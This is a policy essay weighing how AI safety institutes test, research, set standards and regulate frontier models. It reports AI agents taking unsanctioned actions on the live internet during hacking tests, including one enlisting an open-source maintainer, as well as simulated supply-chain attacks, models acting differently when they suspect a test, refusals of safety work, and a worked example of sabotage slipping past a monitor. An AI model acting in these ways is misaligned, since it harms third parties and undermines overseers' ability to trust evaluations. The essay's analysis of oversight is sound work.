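*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. The institute found no sabotage, though the two newer Claude models often refused to do safety work that they described as inappropriate or concerning. It also asked the models to tell records of tests from records of real use, and all four did little better than guessing.

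That is some reassurance that the tests looked realistic. But the institute also measured how often models treated a situation as a test without being prompted to, and the unreleased Opus 4.5 did this only slightly less often than Sonnet 4.5. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, rightly or wrongly, will look safer under test than it is, even if it isn't good at telling tests from real use. The institute accepted that test awareness complicated its findings, which covered only a few scenarios and one kind of sabotage.

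Even a model that never notices it is being tested can pass by luck. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, 300 independent test runs will all go well about 5% of the time. So 300 clean runs can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs, and few institutes could run that many for a task that takes an agent 15 hours.

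### Testing at the right moment

Testing a model just before release has become less useful because some of the danger now comes earlier. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks are emerging during development. OpenAI similarly thought that, for Astra, it had to guard against severe cyber harm both during development and before deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's own tests, so an outside test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the attack.

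UK AISI has had a similar accident. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such instances across 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help its attack. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

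The testers had deliberately created some of the risk. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they give models internet access and turn off some safety filters to see what a criminal might achieve. After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the end of September with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions are necessary, but they may make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker has unrestricted internet access. An institute that tests dangerous models has to accept either less valid tests or some risk of causing the harm it is looking for.

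Some flaws also appear only in the finished product. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web, to learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released version. An institute that stopped work on release day would miss such flaws.

### From findings to repairs

The clearest evidence that testing leads developers to change their systems comes from two company accounts from September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with another weakness to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

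UK AISI spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product fixes, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules and some to further training of its filters. The two teams met about once a week, so the institute could attack a safeguard, wait for OpenAI to strengthen it and attack it again.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protect its Claude models. One attack exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching it.

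This is better evidence than most government programmes can offer, because it links a named tester to a specific repair. But NIST supports its claim of "concrete security improvements" by referring readers to the companies' posts, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to them. The companies had good reason to publicise problems they had already fixed, and readers can't tell which findings they rejected. NIST also describes improvements under CAISI's agreements as voluntary.

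The UK government also credits the institute with helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Neither company mentions delaying or cancelling a release because of these tests. The documented benefit comes much more from months of work on safeguards, some of it after release, than from a single pass-or-fail test. OpenAI thinks ongoing collaboration can be worth more than one-off tests before deployment.

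Governments can act on a finding too. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC used them to urge organisations to repair known flaws within hours, take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored, and practise recovering from an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, admitted that none of this advice was new but argued that it had become more urgent. The test can therefore reduce harm only if its results lead organisations that ignored the same advice before to follow it.

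### The fortyfold rise in jailbreak times

The best-known number in favour of testing comes from UK AISI's attempts to find universal jailbreaks for safeguards against biological misuse. The time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

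It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the institute. The government's announcement doesn't name the two models and notes that protection varies between companies, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or a more careful company made the second model. Developers also had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards against biological misuse, and had other help. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, as well as work with other outside testers.

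Suppose, with invented figures, that the developers and their other testers would have raised the time from 10 minutes to 100 without UK AISI. The institute would then have contributed the remaining fourfold increase, to about 400 minutes, but it would have contributed nothing if they would have reached 400 minutes anyway. No one has published a comparison that would show how much it contributed, such as the progress of similar safeguards that no government had tested. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic describe make it unlikely that UK AISI contributed nothing, but they don't show that it caused the whole increase.

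The measurement may also overstate the strength of safeguards that the institute helped to build. A developer that spends months fixing the holes one team finds will become good at resisting that team, but other attackers might try different methods. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard may therefore be a less reliable measure of its strength than it was in 2025.

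It is also unclear how much harm longer jailbreak times prevent. Once one expert finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, so seven hours of work could serve a thousand criminals. Monitoring helps, because attackers can be banned while they are still developing a jailbreak. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI could develop such attacks only by triggering many warnings, and OpenAI had switched off its account-banning system for the tests. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. But someone locked out of a closed model can turn to an open-weight one, which may be only months behind, so better safeguards on closed models mainly delay such a person.

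### Who lets the testers in

Testing models before release depends on access, which developers have mostly given voluntarily. UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, but in its early years it didn't receive every important model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, notes that only some developers provided access, and only to specific models. Those developers could withdraw access at any time.

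The institutes' access to models then widened. The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 followed that winter. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms, bringing the total to five developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day.

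Britain's first clear setback came on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it. That had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

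On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first and had followed this policy "with every new frontier model" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

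The official's reason is understandable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is sensitive, and a short delay would let American agencies fix some of those flaws. But UK AISI has only a few months before open models catch up with closed ones, and a delay of a few weeks uses up part of that time.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had previously blocked access for testers outside the US, but The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The announcement didn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing new models before release, because the only model Narayan named was Google's, and the reported request hadn't mentioned Google. UK AISI's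 December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it had obtained at least one more OpenAI model, but not when.

The Indian Express quotes Narayan as saying of Britain's position that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether an arrangement will last. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer could always refuse access. The events of September showed that access could also end because a foreign government wanted it to, even if the developer and the institute were both content with the arrangement.

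### What voluntary access does to criticism

An institute that publishes something embarrassing about a model may worry that the developer will withhold the next one. Suppose a harsh report would do 1 unit of good, and access to the developer's future models is worth 20 units. If the report carries a 10% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 2 units, and the institute does better to keep quiet. This incentive exists even if the developer never makes a threat, as long as it is free to refuse access.

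Some of UK AISI's practices fit this worry. Raconteur, a British business publication, found that the institute had tested 22 models, which it kept anonymous, but had published only two detailed evaluations. UK AISI also withheld its biology results for o1. These choices may have had nothing to do with avoiding offence to developers, since details about biological misuse could help people who want to cause harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's reasons were good.

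More recent evidence is encouraging, because voluntary access hasn't stopped the AI Security Institute from publishing unfavourable findings. On 28 September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. In October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in tests the institute ran. It named the models both times, and was later able to test GPT-6.2 Astra. But outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish, and OpenAI may tolerate criticism more easily from a body whose approval it also values.

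An institute can protect itself somewhat by agreeing on publication rules before it sees a result. If it published a short finding for every model within, say, 60 days of release, a critical report would not single out one company. Developers could still refuse to take part, but they would have to do so before knowing how their model did.

### Leaving the tests to developers and private firms

If access is so fragile, the state could leave testing to developers and private evaluators and only check their work. Developers have the models from the start and can test them during training, when some of the danger now appears. Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular already do serious work. A small institute could cover more models by checking results than by running the tests itself.

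An institute can catch errors in a developer's test results by repeating only a sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 50 results, 5 of which are seriously wrong. If the institute repeats 10 of the 50 tests at random, it has about a 69% chance of catching at least one of the wrong results, with a fifth of the work of repeating them all. A developer that knows this has a strong reason to be careful, provided that being caught has consequences.

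But random checks can't cover tests that the developer never ran. Developers' own tests of single models gave little warning that hundreds of OpenAI's agents might cooperate. The state would still need access to the model, often without its safeguards, and enough skilled people to repeat a difficult test. It would struggle to keep such people if they never designed tests of their own. UK AISI has made some checking easier by publishing Inspect, its testing software, which anyone can use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls this a partial safeguard because the software would survive if the institute changed or closed.

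Government evaluators keep their advantage where a test depends on national security information, as the AI Security Institute argues. OpenAI also wants the US federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, through CAISI. It has an interest in this because it wants a single national regime to replace differing state laws, but it is still notable that a developer doesn't think testing should be left to companies.

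The objection therefore holds for much routine work. Developers can run standard tests of coding, reasoning and ordinary hacking throughout training, and the institute can repeat a sample and publish any results that differ. This would leave the institute more time for biological and cyber tests that need classified knowledge, for dangers that developers haven't thought to look for, and for long attempts to break safeguards, which have led to the best-documented fixes.

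## Safety research, standards and national resilience as strategies

Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but somebody still has to make the model safer or protect the people it might harm. A government can pay for research on safer models, write standards for developers, strengthen the country's defences or work with other governments. All four need money that could go to testing, and some need the same few specialists as testing does.

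### Research on safeguards and alignment

UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a post from March 2025, explains why the institute moved beyond risk assessment. The gap between what models could do and the available ways to make them safe was growing fast, and better tests would only have measured it. The institute therefore began hiring researchers and giving grants for work on remedies, both for misuse and for models that act against their operators' instructions.

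The institute addresses the second danger by studying *control*, or ways to catch a model that may be deliberately working against its operators. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software in a week, 10 of these are sabotage, and the staff have time to read 100. A second model ranks the changes by how suspicious they look. If 8 of the 10 land in the top 100 and the staff recognise all 8, 2 still get through. A more capable agent would hide its sabotage better from both the ranking model and the staff. AISI thinks that current control methods stop being reliable once tasks get too hard for humans to check, so it also funds *alignment*, research on making AI systems act as people intend.

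The AI Security Institute's main grant programme for alignment research is the Alignment Project. According to the institute, the project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. If all the money went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000. By the end of October the institute had announced no results from them on its blog, which is unsurprising after eight months.

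The institute's own researchers have produced findings sooner, including some on safeguards for open-weight models. One such safeguard is to delete dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October the AI Security Institute tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, and it may stop casual users. But a well-equipped laboratory might be able to undo it by *fine-tuning*, which means training the released model further on its own data.

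Developers earn billions from these models, so one can reasonably object that they should pay for making them safe. If they would have paid for half of the Alignment Project's work anyway, its £27 million buys only £13.5 million of extra research. The objection is strongest for work that helps a company sell its product, such as improving a chatbot's filters. It is much weaker for safeguards on open-weight models, since a company that sells access to a closed model gains little by making free rivals safer. Companies also have little reason to pay outsiders to prove that their monitoring doesn't work. A government could reduce the subsidy to developers by funding mainly research that they have little reason to fund themselves, or recover it through a levy on them.

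In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) object for a different reason. They fear that UK AISI will overstretch its technical staff, and they don't want it to become a research funder. They would rather have it help choose priorities and lend experts to ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. But supervising grants needn't take many people. If each of the 60 projects needs two weeks of a specialist's time a year, the total is 120 weeks, or between two and three full-time staff.

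### How a test becomes a standard

A testing method usually becomes a standard in stages. First, its developers share it. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it, including the American one. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a playbook that organisations can follow to build a similar testing platform. Public bodies then write down what has worked, invite criticism and revise the text. After that, a formal standards organisation may adopt it. Companies have to follow the standard only when a law, a contract or an insurer requires it.

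On 24 November 2026 the American institute asked for comments by 22 February on a first draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The details of such a document matter because small trials can miss large effects. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners could reliably detect only a tripling of the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many. If a standard let developers run small trials and report "no significant difference", a model that doubled beginners' success rate could easily pass.

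CAISI's place inside NIST helps with this work, because many companies already use NIST's computer security guidance. In October 2026 NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents get out of control during training or tests. It applies existing NIST guidance to five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The document is a useful product for a body with a budget of $10 million a year.

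NIST, NSA and CISA produced their AI incident response practices quickly for government agencies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the work built on a workshop in May and on comments from a NIST consortium, so it took about five months, and the agencies published it three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The uplift draft better supports the complaint, which people often make, that standards are slow, since its comment period will end about a year and a half after the laboratory trial began.

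A more serious objection is that a standard can give official approval to weak practices. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, finds several gaps in the ten practices. The practices are written mainly for developers, although by his reckoning about half of this year's known incidents reached an outside party. The definition of a control incident leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked. The advice on monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. He sells security services, so he has a reason to find gaps, but the gap in the definition looks real. When an agent starts misbehaving, its operator can't yet know whether somebody tricked it, so the same emergency plan should cover both cases.

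The agencies labelled the document version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details of their practices. Regular revision is a fair reply to the objection as long as the text stays voluntary. Revision gets harder once a law or thousands of contracts refer to a particular version.

UK AISI is to write its own standards, and the Prime Minister's Office promised details of them before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. In October, the institute had described the more modest aim of helping to establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", without seeking to impose requirements on developers. The first version will therefore probably be closer to recommendations than to a test that a company can fail.

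### Defences that don't depend on the model

The great advantage of resilience is that it does not depend on which model an attacker uses or whether the model's developer cooperates. A repaired software flaw, for example, is closed to every attacker. UK AISI began funding resilience in October 2024 with grants of up to £200,000 for *systemic safety*, which concerns the systems and institutions that AI affects as well as the models. According to the AI Security Institute, it chose 20 recipients in April 2025, so the programme cost at most £4 million. The institute's blog reports no results from these grants either.

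The government's work on its own defences has produced more visible results. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that two British pilot schemes have helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems, and that ministers are extending the programme. The number is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used or how long the repairs took.

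Repair time matters more than the number of flaws. Suppose a flaw becomes public and attackers need a week to exploit it. A department that takes 30 days to repair it gives them 23 days to break in, while one that takes 5 days gives them none. If AI cuts the attackers' week to one day, they have 29 days to break into the slower department and 4 to break into the faster one. The faster department is no longer safe, but it is exposed for only about a seventh as long as the slower one.

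Finding flaws faster also helps only if somebody repairs them. A review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, found that frontier AI is uncovering flaws faster than many firms can handle, and that a firm's controls and human oversight matter more than which model it uses (summarised by the law firm TLT, 2026). For example, if a bank finds and repairs 100 flaws a month, and a new model doubles the number it finds but the bank hires nobody, its backlog grows by 100 a month. Criminals with a similar model can find the same flaws.

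The problem became public in October 2026. AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and on 22 October governments and companies around the world took sites offline while they protected them, AFP reported. Going offline is a crude defence, but it works if an organisation can manage without the site for a while. The Department for Work and Pensions did much the same in November and still paid people's benefits.

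Most of the new British money goes to defences of this kind. The Prime Minister's Office puts the October budget's package at £500 million, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The package covers testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. UK AISI's extra £120 million is just under a quarter of the total. (A trade association's count of the security measures gave a smaller figure, £415 million.) The government also plans a law that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and has promised a national cyber plan for 9 December.

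The budget provides £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which AFP says will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab is too new to have results, but it could help by detecting outbreaks earlier. If infections start with one person and double every five days, there are 32 after 25 days and 256 after 40, so noticing the outbreak 15 days sooner would leave officials with an eighth as many cases to trace.

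The main objection to resilience is that some attacks would spread too fast for any defence. If a disease doubled every two days, officials would already face almost 6,000 infections on day 25, too many to trace one by one, and a vaccine would still be months away. Resilience also does little about a model that its developer can't control, except make it harder for the model to break into networks.

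That is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone. But a defence that fails against the worst attack can still be worth having, because most attacks are less severe. Repaired networks, for example, also keep out ordinary thieves. Fist and colleagues include resilience among their seven areas for low-regret policies.

### What countries can do together

No country can fully protect itself from AI models through its own rules, because anyone can download an open-weight model released abroad. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gives this as a reason for making AI a central subject of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

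The institutes' international network is the most practical form of cooperation so far. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025 the institutes published a joint exercise in testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. A year later, at a meeting in Seoul, they finished their first guide to good evaluation practice. The network seems to rely mostly on its members' staff time. Pairs of members also make closer arrangements. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian institutes will share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, and work on technical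 standards.

Prime Minister Burnham wants a political agreement as well. He hopes that the G20's leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" when they meet there on 27–28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would rest on four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
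- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Few governments would object to any of these in principle, but their meaning depends on details that diplomats can't settle, such as what counts as an incident. There were 19 instances of unsanctioned behaviour in UK AISI's July hacking tests, with no known harm. A country that counts every unsanctioned action would report 19 incidents, while one that counts only damage would report none, so their totals would not be comparable. Technical bodies can agree on a definition, try it on past cases and check that different teams get the same count.

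They can also replace vague wording with something testable. Charities, officials and companies can all endorse the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched on 4 December. Under these principles, developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Engineers can't measure proportionate responsibility, so a testable version would use something they can, such as how long an operator takes to stop a runaway agent. The acceptable time limit and who should pay for stopping it sooner remain political questions.

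Developers also see an advantage in common measures. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for shared measurements and incident reporting between countries, with the United States in the lead. One set of measurements would presumably be cheaper for OpenAI than several, and easier for it to influence if its own government leads.

One objection is that the states that matter most may not take part. China isn't in the network, though its companies release several of the best open-weight models. The United States is a member, but the White House's request in September kept new models from British testers for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Existing promises are also weak. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a call from Paris on 9 November for independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results. Libnanews' *International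 security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions. According to The Straits Times, Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait for the Manchester summit.

His answer is a "coalition of the willing", which The National reports he will try to build through the G20. It can still share warnings, divide up the work of building tests and help its members repair their networks without China's or America's consent. Its members don't need to have the same rules. Japan's prime minister stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models differently while sharing their assessments of the risks.

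A coalition can't make developers in countries outside it slow down or keep their models closed. That would require an agreement among the leading states, and each would want to check that the others were complying. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend research on *verification*, technology that lets governments confirm compliance without trusting one another. Technical institutes are suited to this research and could start it years before any agreement exists.

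### Comparing the strategies

The table rates the five strategies, including testing. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Strategy | Speed of effect | Dependence on developers' consent | Usefulness against open-weight models | Usefulness if the feared risk proves small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Days to months | High for unreleased models, none for open ones | Moderate: it gives warning but can't recall a model | Low to moderate: mainly reassurance |
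| Safeguards and alignment research | Months for safeguards, years for alignment | High: developers have to adopt the results | Low so far: users can undo most safeguards | Moderate: reliable models are useful anyway |
| Standards | Months for guidance, years for formal standards | High while they remain voluntary | Low, unless the developer follows them before release | Moderate: buyers can compare products |
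| Resilience | Days for a software repair, years for old equipment | Very low | High | High: it also stops ordinary crime and disease |
| International cooperation | Months for shared tests, years for a compact | Mixed: low for defences, high for access to models | Moderate: members share warnings and defences | Moderate: members avoid repeating work |

Resilience does best in three of the four columns, but it depends on testing more than the table shows. Defenders can't repair everything at once, and tests can show them which attacks are becoming easier. This is why UK AISI's simulated networks are useful to hospitals and electricity companies. Resilience also makes early warnings more useful, because a hospital benefits from a warning only if it can act on it.

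Testing and research also support each other. Attempts to break safeguards give researchers problems to solve, and research on detecting sandbagging helps testers decide whether to believe a reassuring result. Standards should generally come after both. A detailed standard for monitoring AI agents would be the weak practice that critics fear if it were written before anyone knew which monitors work. Once a method has been shown to work, a standard spreads it to developers that no institute has time to visit, and the network can spread it to other countries.

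The strategies compete for staff less than one might expect from their budgets. Resilience work mostly needs system administrators and epidemiologists, who wouldn't be testing models anyway. Safeguards research, however, needs the same people who break safeguards in tests. An institute that wants more of this research without weakening its testing would do better to fund universities than to reassign its own staff.

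## Whether an institute should also have regulatory powers

Testing, research, standards and shared defences all work better when developers cooperate, but most AI safety institutes can't require them to. A legislature could give an institute legal powers, or give those powers to a regulator that uses the institute's findings. Some powers would interfere with an institute's present work much more than others.

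### Four powers

A power of *access* lets officials order a developer to hand over information, such as incident records, and a model, often with its safeguards switched off. An institute with this power would no longer depend on developers to volunteer access, but it still couldn't decide what happens to the model.

Under a power to require *safety evidence*, a developer must show that a model is safe enough before training continues or the model goes on sale. This power matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a law banned models that more than double a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. In the trial with 153 beginners, models multiplied that chance by an estimated 1.4 or about that, with a range that reached 2.62. Because the range extends above 2, the models would come off sale if developers had to prove that they met the limit, but would stay on sale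 if officials had to prove that they broke it.

A power to *stop* lets officials pause training, delay a release or take a model off the market. It can prevent harm directly, but a mistaken order harms everyone who relies on the model, and an order achieves little once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

A power to *punish* covers fines and prosecutions. If no one held this power, a developer could ignore the other three powers, but the institute itself doesn't need it, because a court or another agency can impose the penalty.

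### Three ways to arrange them

The British and American institutes have none of these powers. The European Union has given all four to a single body under its AI Act. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, proposes a separate regulator alongside the British institute.

| Design | Access | Safety evidence | Stopping | Punishing | Sources |
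|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory institute alone (UK AISI, CAISI) | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | None | None | Joint Committee on Human Rights; Transformer |
| Institute beside a regulator (Commons committee's plan) | Required by law | Regulator can demand independent verification | Regulator can pause training, block a release or suspend a service | Regulator enforces the rules, and misuse becomes a crime | SCL |
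| One body for both (EU AI Office) | Required by law | Required by law | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fines | The EU's AI Act |

### An advisory institute alone

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing isn't enough if nobody can block the release of a model that fails. In October 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protections, the institute's policy lead, Nuala Polo, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the proposed duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not on the AI companies.

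Defenders of advisory institutes reply that companies are more open with testers who can't punish them. An engineer can show such a tester a half-finished safeguard, but might have to ask a lawyer before showing it to a regulator. OpenAI quickly fixed flaws that CAISI found and has met regularly with UK AISI's testers, which supports this view.

An institute without powers can also have influence. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI. Neither institute could compel anyone, so the difference must have come from something else, perhaps money, staff or standing within government. (CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies didn't list.)

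But these examples mostly concern repairs that the developer wanted to make anyway, so they show little about what happens when a finding would delay a profitable launch. Developers do sometimes delay their own work. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic said it was postponing the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Under the advisory design, however, each company decides whether to wait and for how long, so a rival can go ahead without delay.

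### The Commons committee's plan

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from UK AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But they use different safety thresholds, and each company judges whether its own models meet them.

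The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, most of which correspond to one of the four powers. Three concern access and information: officials have no legal right to examine models, developers have no duty to report incidents and near misses, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Two concern safety evidence, because nobody has to verify developers' claims independently or assess high-risk systems before release. Three concern stopping development or release, because Britain has weak controls on training, testing and internal use, no power to halt unsafe development, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The ninth gap is liability and redress for victims. The tenth, which the committee lists first, is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.

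To fill these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would set the acceptable level of risk because they answer to Parliament. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. This division addresses a common worry that engineers in expert bodies will make moral decisions and call them technical. It also requires ministers to make decisions they have avoided. In the example of the trial with 153 beginners, they would have to set the limit and decide who must prove that a model exceeds it or stays within it.

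Separating the institute from the regulator may protect developers' candour less than it seems to. If the regulator acts on UK AISI's findings, developers will soon treat the institute's testers as the regulator's investigators. The institute could promise to report only serious dangers and keep minor faults confidential while the developer fixes them. But someone would have to define "serious" in advance, and the regulator would be acting on incomplete information.

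The regulator would also need people who can understand a test result. If it hired 30 of UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff, the institute would lose almost a third of them. If it hired none, it might be unable to judge the evidence that developers submit. Britain would probably have to pay for additional specialists under this plan.

A British law would have limited effect on AI developed or used abroad. A regulator could inspect Google DeepMind's work in London but would find it much harder to pause a training run in an American data centre. It could stop an American company from selling a model in Britain, which would protect British customers from a faulty product but not British networks from an attacker using the model abroad. Such a ban might also deprive the people defending those networks of a useful tool.

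Some critics oppose any new regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, wants existing regulators to apply shared principles instead (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The equality, data protection and communications regulators told MPs and peers in February that they preferred a coordinating body to one super-regulator, according to Computer Weekly. They have a point about AI in lending or hiring, where knowledge of the field matters. But none of the three can refuse or pre-approve a new AI product, so coordinating them wouldn't create a power to stop one. Their objection is much stronger against the single regulator for all AI that the human rights committee wants than against a regulator for a few high-risk systems.

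#### The government's position

In February 2024 the previous government acknowledged that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced AI. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee then asked the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a level of model performance. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the Labour government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

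Ministers have since avoided committing themselves. In April 2026, Narayan said that UK AISI's role was to build evidence, and that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament). In September, the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* comments that such a power would work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. In a letter to the committee that month, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

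Twelve days after the committee's report, Prime Minister Burnham announced that he would chair a Cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent and to work with UK AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. These steps give AI more attention from the prime minister but leave the institute in an advisory role. By convention, governments reply to select committee reports within two months, so a formal reply is due by mid-January 2027.

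### One body that tests and enforces

The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

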